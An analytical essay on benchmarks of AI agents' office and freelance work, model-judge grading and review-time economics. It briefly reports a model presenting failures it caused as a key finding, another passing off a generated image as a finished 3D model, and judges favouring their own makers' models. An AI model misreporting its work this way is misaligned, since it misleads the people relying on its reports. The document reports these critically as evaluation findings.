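Neither APEX-Agents nor BankerToolBench sets a human score beside the models' scores. Two other tests do report one, and both figures need some care.

*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou et al., 2026) tests agents in simulated computer folders belonging to five fictional employees at an internet company, including a logistics manager, a product manager and a researcher. The folders hold 20,476 files of 74 types, including old versions and chat logs. For each of 388 tasks, an agent has to work out which files are relevant. It earns credit for the result and for intermediate decisions, such as using the right version of a file. The best combination of model and harness met about 60% of the criteria, and the average was 43.3%. People working with AI tools met 80.7%.

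The 80.7% score comes from a person and an AI system working together, so the 20-point gap between it and the best agent's score does not show how far agents are from human level. The person alone might have scored 60%, which the best agent would already match, or 85%, which would mean the tools made the work worse. The result does suggest that a person can still add something to an agent's work, at least with the models in this test, such as GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7, which were not the strongest available in 2026.

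OmegaUse-OfficeVal, a test by Zhou and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, has 100 office tasks of the kind a manager might give an assistant or intern. The tasks take people 2.32 hours on average. At least two junior workers did each task without AI, and the best of their files for each task scored 27.79 out of 100 on average. The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 17.91, at a cost of $1.48 and about half an hour per task. The marking is severe, because a file that fails any check of basic usability gets zero, which happened to 29% of these human files.

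A score of 17.91 out of 100 is low, but it is nearly two thirds of the human score. The comparison also favours the people, since the researchers picked the best of at least two human files for each task. The test included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so we can't tell from it whether the strongest models of 2026 would have outscored the junior workers.

### What lowers the scores

Koc and colleagues describe AutomationBench, a test of routine work across business software. It has 600 public workflows in 47 simulated apps and includes misleading records and company rules among the data. A program checks whether the apps end up in the right state. OpenAI reports 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, announced in July 2026, and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, announced in September. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. OpenAI's score more than doubled between the two releases, so scores may not stay low for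 long, although these are OpenAI's own figures and use each model's best result at any effort setting.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have scores on several of these tests. The table also includes ShellBench, the test of personal errands described earlier, and Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, whose tax edition contains 50 professional assignments. A dash means the sources give no score for that model.

| Test | What the agent works from | What counts | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
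|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis office tasks | A short brief and the files to edit | Partial credit | 98% | 98% |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | A project's files, email and chat | Every criterion | 73.5% | – |
| ShellBench | A personal workspace, typically with 188 files | Every criterion | 47.0% | 62.5% |
| AutomationBench | Records in business apps, some of them misleading | Correct final state | – | 41.4% |
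| DAYJOB: Tax | Client records, about 36 files per assignment | At least 95% of the rubric | 9.2% | 4.8% |

Stricter marking can't explain why Opus 5.5 passed only 73.5% of tasks on APEX-Agents 1.1 and 47.0% on ShellBench. Only the first test in the table gives partial credit, but Opus 5.5 earned full marks on 50 of that test's 52 tasks, so its strict pass rate there would also have been about 96%.

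Difficulty operating the software doesn't explain the low scores either. Zhou and colleagues ran one model, Kimi K2.6, in three versions of the same harness. When it could only control the screen, it scored 68.90 on the short office tasks of an older test, OSWorld, but 0.78 on OmegaUse-OfficeVal. Letting it write code instead raised the OfficeVal score to 14.41, still about half the junior workers' score. Writing code removed most of the difficulty of operating the programs, but the agent still had to understand a two-hour assignment and produce a usable file.

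Finding the relevant information remains one difficulty. On APEX-Agents 1.1, Bennett and colleagues recorded how often each model searched the project's messages, which contained some of the preferences needed for the tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 93.1% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%, even though they were told in the instructions that useful information might be there. When the models did search, they passed more often, with a gain of 24.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 29.7% for Kimi K3. Some runs therefore failed because the model didn't look, and a developer could probably reduce these failures by training a model to check its messages before it starts, just as a better prompt made GPT-5 look at its own slides.

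Reconciling sources is harder, because the agent has to work out which one is correct. A budget may exist in four versions, with the final one attached to an email and an older one in a folder marked "final". Tang and colleagues found that every agent they tested had the same two main weaknesses, which were tracing how files derive from one another and understanding many different types of file. Before building the test, they had studied 154 real tasks from Lark, ByteDance's office software. Agents were good at operating complicated interfaces and using tools, but struggled with large, scattered collections of documents, leaving out important information and contradicting themselves.

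An agent also can't always learn what matters from the request. DAYJOB: Tax requires agents to go through a client's records and notice issues the client may have overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts. The 95% threshold for passing is strict, and human tax advisers might often fall short of it too. But a more detailed prompt would be little help, because clients can't mention issues they have overlooked.

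## Testing whether an employer or client would accept the work

A client who commissions a floor plan usually has no second plan to compare it with. They want one they can give to a builder, and a wrong measurement makes it useless to them even if most other freelancers would have drawn a worse one. A file is acceptable if it is good enough to hand over without repair. It can fall short of that and still win a blind comparison, which only requires it to be better than one particular person's file.

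An employer may accept work that loses a comparison with a human expert's. In GDPval, for example, experts rated about half of GPT-5's losing deliverables as usable, and a busy employer might have taken those. A winning deliverable may still need repairs before an employer would accept it. Acceptance also depends on the buyer, since a café owner paying for a logo will overlook flaws that would lead a bank to send it back.

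### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already done. Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the freelancer's deliverable. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took more than 100 hours, which raises the mean to 28.9 hours.

The researchers came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. They hired 358 freelancers through the marketplace Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each piece of past work. They started with 550 projects and removed those that didn't suit a test, including any that required talking to the client. Work that depends on a team, such as project management, is also missing. The freelancers probably chose work they were proud of, so the human deliverables may be better than the average Upwork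 job.

Graders read the brief, open the freelancer's deliverable as the reference and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. Three graders judge each file, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. Unlike GDPval's graders, they know which file is the AI's, which could make them harsher.

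Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project but dropped it because a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes a test in which Upwork did use rubrics. Upwork picked 322 jobs in which the client had accepted a freelancer's work, and expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each. An agent completed a job only if it met every criterion the freelancers had marked critical or important. But Upwork used only fixed-price jobs with one milestone and a clear scope, for which criteria are easiest to write. The overall judgement that Mazeika and colleagues prefer is better suited to work with faults that nobody thought to list.

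The grading is also quick, which is a weakness. Graders had at most 20 minutes per file and took 11.4 on average. That is enough time to notice that a video lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes, one of the failures they found, but it may not be enough to find a bad reference on the ninth sheet of a financial model.

The graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is poor evidence of how well they agree on borderline work. At launch they rejected nearly everything, and two graders who each accepted 3% of files at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's deliverables become more complex.

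Human level on the Index is uncertain because nobody has published a score for a second freelancer. It is below 100%, because a second freelancer would sometimes do a worse job than the first. The automation rate counts both wins and ties, so human level is at least 50% and rises with the share of ties. It is probably well above 50%, because a reasonable client would often find two competent freelancers' work equally acceptable.

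### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The table shows the best-known scores. The last column is the rate multiplied by 240, and a dash means the published scores come without a budget.

| Agent or model | Published | By | Budget per project | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | Index team | $30 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Cowork | before July 2026 | Index team | – | 4.2% | 10 |
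| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | Index team | $50 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | Index team | $50 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | Index team | $150 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | Anthropic | – | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | Anthropic | – | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | Anthropic | – | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Anthropic | – | 41.3% | 99 |

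The launch scores ranged from 0.8% to 2.5%, or two to six projects, so the ranking of the first agents means very little. Manus's six projects were also low-paying, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. In January 2026 Jason Hausenloy, one of the Index's researchers, told The Washington Post (2026) that models were "not close to being able to automate real jobs in the economy", which fit the scores at the time. By November the best score was more than sixteen times the best launch score.

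Better models account for only part of that rise. When the benchmark launched, agents had fairly basic tools and could spend at most $30 per task, according to the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm. Graders found 35.7% of deliverables incomplete and 17.6% corrupted or otherwise technically broken. A better harness can prevent some of these failures without a better model.

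*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a much more generous setup for the July round. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, each with a Linux desktop and more than 30 professional programs. They had up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor when the work needed one. A second agent acted as a critic. It opened the finished files, took screenshots, checked them against the brief and sent the work back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center found that the critic improved results but doesn't say by how much, and no scores have been published for the older models in the new setup. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the increase from 4.2% to 8.3% is due to Opus 4.8 itself.

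Fable 5's budget was $150, three times that of the other two models, because it cost more per token (the units of text that models read and write). The higher budget let it finish most of its projects and is reasonable for testing what the model can do. It is less attractive to a client, since $150 is three quarters of the median freelancer's price.

Fable 5's score has also changed since its release. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported it as 16.1% in July, and it is now 15.8%. According to the Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), US export controls had interrupted the test when Fable 5 had done only 218 of the 240 projects. Counting the other 22 as failures would have given 14.6%. The July score corresponds to 35 passes out of 218 and the current one to 38 out of 240, so it seems that three of the missing 22 passed. By any of these figures, Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as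 Opus 4.8.

The 41.3% calls for more caution because its source, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, is a product page for the model that got that score. Scale Labs graded the July work, but Anthropic's table doesn't list the graders or budgets for the November scores. The November scores may well be Scale's, since the Index team invites developers to have their models evaluated. Comparing scores within the table is more useful than comparing them with July's. If Anthropic's four scores come from the same setup, Fable 5.2 completed 99 projects and Fable 5.1 only 43. The standard error on 41.3% is about 3.2 points, so luck can't explain a gap that large. Extra effort probably doesn't explain it either, because Fable 5.2 ran at its "high" setting, which isn't its highest.

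Even at 41.3%, Fable 5.2 is below parity with the freelancers, but AI does not always fail the Index.

Some of the rejected work shows how the failures are changing. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, along with realistic pictures of it. Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded, and the Center for AI Safety judged that no client would accept it. Another client wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a malformed, untextured block. The team's experimental AI grader, which greatly overstated the newest models' scores, would probably miss that kind of fake.

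On the Index, agents do about as well, or slightly better, on projects that took the freelancer more hours, whereas on GDPval win rates fell as tasks got longer. This is probably because of the mix of work. Transcribing a piece of music is quick for a trained person but still beyond the models, while digital art that takes a person hours takes a model minutes.

### How much of this is office work?

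Little of the work on Scale Labs' leaderboard is professional office work. Most of the projects are design, video, 3D and similar media work, and the leaderboard gives each model a single score across all of them. A model could therefore raise its automation rate by improving greatly at animation, without getting better at preparing budgets.

The few results for office-type work are anecdotal, and they look better than the average. Even in 2025, when agents were failing at least 97% of the projects, Mazeika and colleagues listed report writing, data retrieval and code for interactive charts among the things the agents did well. The Washington Post found that the AI versions of one project, a dashboard of World Happiness Report data, looked adequate at first glance, but a dashboard can look right while showing the wrong numbers.

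Anthropic's own table gives reason for caution in applying the jump to 41.3% to office work. On AA-Briefcase, the Artificial Analysis test that includes the banking scenario described earlier, Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the rubric, compared with 61.5% for Fable 5.1. In head-to-head ratings on the same test, Fable 5.2 came slightly behind Opus 5.5. AutomationBench, which tests workflows in business software, shows a larger gain, from 31.4% to 51.4%. Fable 5.2 therefore seems better at some office work, but its lead on the Index may come more from 3D design and animation, which Anthropic advertises among its strengths. For most everyday knowledge work, the company recommends starting with Opus 5.5, presumably partly because of price, even though that model completed only about half as many of the Index's projects.

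### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI uses an employer's standard. Its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own job to the best agents available at the time, but they failed every task he gave them. In Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job*, he proposes picking tasks that people do at work and regularly checking how much AI has improved at them.

In October 2026 Epoch extended the idea to 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each received roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help. These tasks are closer to office work than most of the Remote Labor Index, but they reflect the work of one small research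 organisation.

The rubrics in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) contain the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of the work if a person had submitted it.

Two of the failures are instructive because they had no obvious sign, such as a missing file or broken formula. Epoch asked Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's house style. The model put so much information in the chart that it was hard to read, whereas an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. In a pilot experiment, a small trial before a larger study, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models and limit how many tokens they could use. It set the limit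 too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which would have misled anyone who read only the write-up.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November, after both companies had released new models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of many benchmarks. Two Claude models met the lower standard Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. An organisation that buys such analyses from contractors could therefore reasonably use either of these models instead, but one that expects an employee's standard of work could not.

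The October and November results show no gain for OpenAI's models and a 17-point gain for Anthropic's, but they are comparable only if the tasks, rubrics and grading stayed the same, and Epoch's set of tasks does change. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing a task that models can do lowers the average score, so a later model can improve and still get the same score. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, it could find in every round that no model meets its standard, however much of its work AI has taken over.

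The 17-point gap within the November round is sounder evidence, because both models faced the same test. But it rests on only 11 tasks, so raising the score on one from 40% to 80% moves the average by 3.6 points. The ranking also depends on the kind of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. They called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive.

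Epoch's standard may also be stricter than the one it applies to people in practice. A new employee's manager would return a flawed first draft with comments and judge the second version.

### Does 65% of a rubric mean 65% of the way to automation?

It would if the criteria were equally difficult and each was useful on its own. A list of 100 phone numbers nearly meets those conditions. If 65 are right, the list is worth about 65% of a perfect one, as long as somebody can tell which 65 are right.

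Epoch's tasks are different, and Hong and colleagues reject this reading of their score. Models may have earned their points on the easier criteria. For example, they can propose promising research directions but struggle to turn them into experiments that someone could run. The missing 35% may therefore take much longer than the first 65%. Criteria also depend on one another. In the pilot experiment, clear prose and tidy charts would have made the false finding more convincing, so meeting those criteria would not have made up for missing the important one.

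The spread of the points across tasks matters as much as the total. If a model scored 100% on seven of the 11 tasks and about 4% on the other four, its average would be 65%, and Epoch could hand over seven tasks to it. If it scored 65% on all 11, the average would be the same, but Epoch could hand over none. The October results resembled the second case in that no task reached the standard.

This argument doesn't show that automation is far away, because if many tasks are one or two faults short of acceptable, a modest improvement could make many of them acceptable at once. This may have happened on the Remote Labor Index between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, when 56 more projects became acceptable. A mean score doesn't show whether the few remaining faults are easy or hard to fix. Finding out would require checking the failed criteria task by task to see which ones persist from one model to the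 next.

### Practitioners' own assessments

The strongest case that models are now close to expert level comes from Mollick, who used Fable 5.2 before its public launch. Among other things, he asked it for a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month.

Fable 5.2 considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning, before the work went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and added prices and a marketing plan. Mollick, who grades business plans for a living, would have been impressed to get this one from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. He thinks it could work, with a few hours of human help each week.

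This is good evidence, because he knows what such plans usually look like. But MBA students are not experienced founders, so his comparison supports a rating closer to "very good junior" on the levels set out earlier. He was also judging only a plan. He stopped the experiment before any customer could decide whether to pay, partly because he worried that the business would take people's money and give them something poor in return. The model's estimate of its own chance of success was 20% to 40%.

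The gaps Mollick describes are mostly in taste and judgement. After he rejected the joyless first version of the poetry course, Fable 5.2 produced a childish game in which the user had to ring bells. When he wanted to know why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it wrote confident readings without considering what W. H. Auden, who had taught the original course, said about those poems. Neither Mollick nor the other AI systems he used for checking found a major factual error. The model made each repair in minutes but noticed none of the problems by itself. Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions.

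Reviewers of GPT-6 Astra came to a similar view in September. In *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, they report that the model produced consulting work they wanted to keep. This is a form of acceptance, although the reviewers were judging work done for themselves. They also warn that a beautiful first result isn't always a finished product, and that the model tended to add text and interface elements nobody had asked for. The bankers who rated AI deliverables for BankerToolBench found none they could send on unchanged, but they were rating models from early 2026, and a deal might depend on the files they checked.

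Mollick's enthusiasm exceeds the test scores partly because he gave the models more attempts. He sent work back, as a manager would with a junior, and got a better version within minutes. The models Epoch tested had one attempt, and on the Remote Labor Index the only reviewer who could return the work was another AI. A client who is willing to comment on a first draft can probably get acceptable work from Fable 5.2 on more than 41.3% of such projects. How many more depends on whether the client can spot what is wrong, which is easy with a boring website and much harder with an experiment whose main finding comes from a mistake in the setup.

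## Using an AI model as the grader

Many of the scores quoted so far came from model judges (AI models that grade other models' work), because human graders are slower and more expensive. A single comparison in GDPval took an expert over an hour. But model judges make mistakes of their own, and those mistakes can grow as the models they grade improve.

### How a model judge works

A model judge receives a prompt with the task, the work and a question. It may compare two submissions or mark one against a rubric. AA-Briefcase uses both methods, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its judges mark each criterion as pass or fail, and compare pairs of submissions on depth of analysis and on presentation.

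AA-Briefcase's rubric judges can't check citations against their sources because they never receive the source files that a submission cites. The prompt tells them to assess whether a citation is present, specific and well formed, not whether the source supports it. Invented results with a well-formed citation, like the drug trials in BankerToolBench, could therefore pass unless the rubric happened to contain the right figures.

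Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of legal work, has a separate check for invented claims. One AI judge lists claims that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and another re-examines each claim and dismisses the first judge's weak objections. If any serious invention remains, the model scores zero on the task.

### What 66% and 71% agreement mean

OpenAI trained a judge based on GPT-5 to compare GDPval deliverables as human experts do. Patwardhan and colleagues found that it agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. They excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the judge couldn't grade them reliably, for example because it had no internet access. They don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

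The judge is about 16 points above the 50% expected by chance and the experts are about 21 points above it, so the five-point gap matters more than it first appears to.

A simple calculation shows how often each might be wrong. Suppose that one file in every pair is really better, that nobody declares a tie, and that each expert independently picks the better file with probability *p*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

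*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.708,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.82. If the judge picks the better file with probability *a*, it agrees with an expert when

*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) = 0.657,

which gives *a* ≈ 0.74. On these assumptions the judge is wrong about a quarter of the time and an expert about 18% of the time.

By the same calculation, a model that produced the better file on every task would win only about 82% of comparisons judged by human graders. To win 75%, the standard suggested earlier for "reliably better", a model would need to produce the better file on nearly 90% of tasks.

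Real comparisons vary more, since some pairs have an obvious winner and others have none. Experts with different tastes can also disagree without either being wrong. Using more graders helps with random mistakes, and a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time in this example. It doesn't help with mistakes that most experts share, such as overlooking a bad formula in a well-formatted workbook.

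Agreement also depended on the model being graded, and was highest for weaker models, whose files were easier to tell from the professionals'. GPT-4o lost about 87% of its comparisons, so a judge that always chose the human's file would have agreed with the experts that often. High agreement on weak models is therefore poor evidence that a judge can grade strong ones.

A grader's random mistakes matter less when a test only has to rank models, because they tend to cancel out over many comparisons. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that, on tasks with known correct answers, rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy.

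### A judge that was right about old models and wrong about new ones

An AI judge can rank models well and still be far off about how good they are. The Center for AI Safety built a judge for the Remote Labor Index that opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them as a client would and decides whether to accept the AI's version. The team calibrated it on four older models, setting one threshold so that it accepted about the same share of their work as people had, and then used it on two newer models.

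| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

With other reasonable thresholds, the judge overestimated scores by a factor of roughly 3 for GPT-5.5 and 2.5 for Opus 4.8. Its ranking of the models was still close to the human ranking (correlation 0.90). But it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, higher than the 15.8% that people gave Fable 5, a much better model on this test.

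The judge became less accurate on the newer models. It accepted only about 3% of the older models' work, so it can't have wrongly accepted much more than 3% of their failures. Of GPT-5.5's 240 deliverables, the judge accepted about 43 and people accepted 15. The judge must therefore have wrongly accepted at least about 28 of the 225 that people rejected, or about 12%.

The Center's explanation is that grading this work requires the same computer skills that agents still lack. In the bathroom project described earlier, only someone who opened the 3D file would have noticed that GPT-5.5's picture was a fake. A grader that can't reliably use the 3D program has to judge the work by the picture. Missing and corrupted files, which were common among the first agents' failures, are much easier to detect.

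A judge that accepts some bad work by mistake overestimates better models by less, because less of their work is bad. If a judge accepted all the good work and 12% of the bad, a model that deserved 41% would score about 48%, an overestimate of less than a fifth. Dividing every judge's score by three would therefore not correct the problem.

### Missed faults and invented faults

MBABench-2.0 grades 20 of its 129 criteria with fixed rules, including whether the final answers are right, and uses an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the rest. Poeltl and colleagues first tested the agent on correct workbooks and on versions with a single planted fault. It missed 3.4% of the planted faults and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the clean examples.

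The AI judge did worse on agents' real work than on workbooks with planted faults. Human experts marked 12 workbooks from four agents, so the judge's marks could be compared with theirs on 1,152 criteria. The judge's accuracy was 96.4%, but it missed 11.1% of the real faults, more than three times the rate for planted ones. It also reported a fault in 1.82% of the cases where the workbook met the criterion.

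These percentages imply that the workbooks contained about 220 real faults, and that the judge missed about 25 of them and flagged about 17 faults that didn't exist. A judge that marked every criterion as met would have been about 81% accurate, so the overall accuracy of 96.4% is less impressive than it sounds.

The missed faults push the pass rate up. If a workbook has two violations in the most important group of criteria, where the pass rule allows one, the judge must catch both to fail it on that group. Ignoring invented faults, the chance of that is

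0.889² ≈ 79%,

so about one such workbook in five would get through. Invented faults do much less damage, because the pass rule leaves room for a few of them. Poeltl and colleagues calculate that a perfect workbook would pass 94.6% of the time. They therefore treat the pass rate as an upper bound, and the best agent's true share of acceptable workbooks is probably below the reported 16%.

The choice of judge also affects the scores. When Fable 5.1 regraded 303 attempts by three agents, the ranking stayed the same but scores fell by 1.9 points on average. If a benchmark switches to a stricter judge between two model releases, progress will look slower than it was.

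### Ratings from comparisons between models

GDPval-AA applies pairwise judging to GDPval's 220 public tasks. Artificial Analysis runs each model in its own harness and pairs its submissions with those of other models. For most comparisons, it draws a judge from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The judge sees the task, the reference files and the two submissions, labelled A and B at random.

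A statistical model then finds the ratings that best explain all the results, counting a tie as half a win for each side. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that a model rated *A* beats one rated *B* is

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The current version, v2.1, also adjusts for the judges' reliability, so the formula is only a rough guide to its ratings.

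Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each score has a margin of error of about 26 points either way, so the three are effectively tied.

These ratings don't show whether the models are better than a professional. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the scale needs a fixed point, and v2.1 uses a model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, set at 1600. The ratings could be the same even if every model on the list did worse work than a new office junior.

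Placing people on the scale requires rating their work too. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1000 in GDPval-AA v2, the previous version. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* gives launch ratings of 1818 for Claude Fable 5, 1638 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1531 for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5's rating is 531 points above the human rating, which by the formula means it would beat the professionals in over 95% of comparisons. In OpenAI's human-graded test, it won or tied only 84.9%. The AI judges may score the model's work higher than people do. The difference between the two results could also arise because the harness was different, or because a rating can reflect a chain of results against weaker models instead of direct comparisons with human work. The rating lead therefore doesn't establish a 95% win rate with human graders.

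Ratings from different versions can't be combined either. On the original scale, systems-analysis.ru lists Opus 4.8 at 1890, about 250 points above its rating on the human-anchored scale. Subtracting 1000 from a v2.1 rating therefore doesn't show how far a model is ahead of people.

### How to check a judge

Human graders should regrade a sample of the work whenever a new model is tested, because an AI judge that graded the last model accurately may not do so for the new one. The sample should include both work the judge accepted and work it rejected.

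For GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, graders could check all 43 accepted deliverables and a random 40 of the 197 rejected ones. With three graders per file at 11.4 minutes each, this would take about 47 hours, compared with 137 for all 240 projects. Suppose they approved 14 of the accepted files and one of the rejected ones. The one approval in 40 would stand for about five among all 197 rejected files, so the estimated automation rate would be

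(14 + 197/40) / 240 ≈ 8%.

One approval among the rejected files changes this estimate by two points, so if the judge seems to reject good work, it would be worth paying for a larger sample of those files.

The results should include two error rates: the share of bad work the judge accepts and the share of good work it rejects, because overall accuracy can hide both.

Testers also need to check whether the judge favours models from its own company. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5-based judge agreed less with experts when grading work by strong OpenAI models. They link this to evidence that models often prefer their own answers. A judge from a company with no model in the test would avoid the problem, but few capable judges come from such companies.

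Regrading the same files with a rival company's model is more practical. Poeltl and colleagues did this on MBABench-2.0 and found no sign of favouritism. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 11.3 points with an OpenAI judge and by 11.6 with an Anthropic one. A mixed panel like GDPval-AA's also limits the influence of any one company's judge. Muse and Kimi came second and third there, even though neither model's developer has a judge on the panel.

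Judges from different companies may share a preference, though, such as for longer or more polished files, which can be found by comparing their grades with human grades but not with one another's. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes a statistical method that compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with those it gives other models' answers, adjusting for quality ratings from an independent grader, such as a person. The sample that people regrade for each new model could supply those ratings.

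## Counting the time spent checking and correcting

An agent may build a workbook in minutes, but the employer also pays for someone's time to check it and correct any errors. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated these costs for GDPval. GPT-5 alone was about 90 times faster than the experts, but once they counted review and rework, using it made an expert only about 1.12 times faster.

### One attempt, then human repair

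In the simplest version of their calculation, an expert gives the task to a model and reviews the file that comes back. If the file is good enough, the work is finished. If not, the expert discards it and does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's time, *R* is the time the review takes, *H* is the time an expert needs without AI, and *w* is the model's win rate, which stands in for the chance that the file is good enough.

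On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. Dividing 404 by 90 gives an *M* of about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5, whose win rate in this calculation was 39%. So

*T* = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

and the speed-up is 404/360 ≈ 1.12. The expert saves 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours.

The same formula shows how good a model must be before it is worth trying. Each attempt costs *M* + *R*, or 113.5 minutes, whether or not it succeeds, and a success saves the 404 minutes of doing the task by hand. The attempt therefore pays off on average only if

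*w* > (*M* + *R*)/*H* = 113.5/404 ≈ 28%.

The table applies the formula to several win rates, keeping the other numbers fixed.

| Win rate | Corresponds to | Expected time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | GPT-4o | 467 minutes | 0.87 |
| 28% | Break-even | 404 minutes | 1.0 |
| 39% | GPT-5 | 360 minutes | 1.12 |
| 85% | About GPT-5.5's rate of wins and ties | 174 minutes | 2.3 |
| 100% | A model that never fails | 114 minutes | 3.6 |

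GPT-4o would have slowed the experts down. A model with an 85% win rate would make them 2.3 times faster, with review taking up almost two thirds of the remaining time. Even a model that never fails would make them only 3.6 times faster, because they would still have to review every file. At an 85% win rate, halving the review time would raise the speed-up from 2.3 to 3.4 times, while making the model instantaneous would barely change it.

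The calculation for cost works the same way. Each task costs $361 in expert time, $86 to review and about 76 cents for a GPT-5 attempt. The expected cost with GPT-5 is about $307, 1.18 times cheaper than having the expert do the task alone. The break-even win rate is 24%.

An expert who gets a bad file could also ask the model to try again. If every attempt has the same chance of success, it takes 1/*w* attempts on average to get a good file, so the expected time is

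(*M* + *R*)/*w* = 113.5/0.39 ≈ 291 minutes,

a speed-up of 1.39. Retrying helps only above the same 28% threshold. With GPT-4o it would more than double the time the work takes. Patwardhan and colleagues think this calculation is too hard on the model, because an expert would improve the prompt after a failure and review the next file faster. But failures also tend to repeat, as they did on APEX-Agents, so an expert could waste a lot of time on retries.

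### How far to trust the formula

The weakest assumption is that a file is good enough if and only if it wins a comparison. Experts judged many of GPT-5's losing files usable, and rated only about 18% of all its deliverables unfit for use. An employer who accepted the other 82% would get a speed-up of about 2.2, nearly double the published figure. An employer as strict as the bankers in BankerToolBench would have accepted nothing unchanged, which makes *w* zero. With GDPval's times, trying the model first would then lengthen a 404-minute job to 518 minutes.

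That last figure assumes the expert throws away every flawed draft, which few people would do if only the labels were wrong. Suppose repairing a failed draft takes a fraction *f* of the time needed to start from nothing. The last term then becomes (1 − *w*)*fH*, and with *f* at one half, GPT-5's speed-up rises to 1.7. If *f* is below about 0.72, the model saves time even when every draft needs repair. But *f* can exceed 1, since understanding and fixing somebody else's workbook may take longer than building a new one. GDPval doesn't measure *f*, although *f* probably matters more to an employer than a few points on the win rate.

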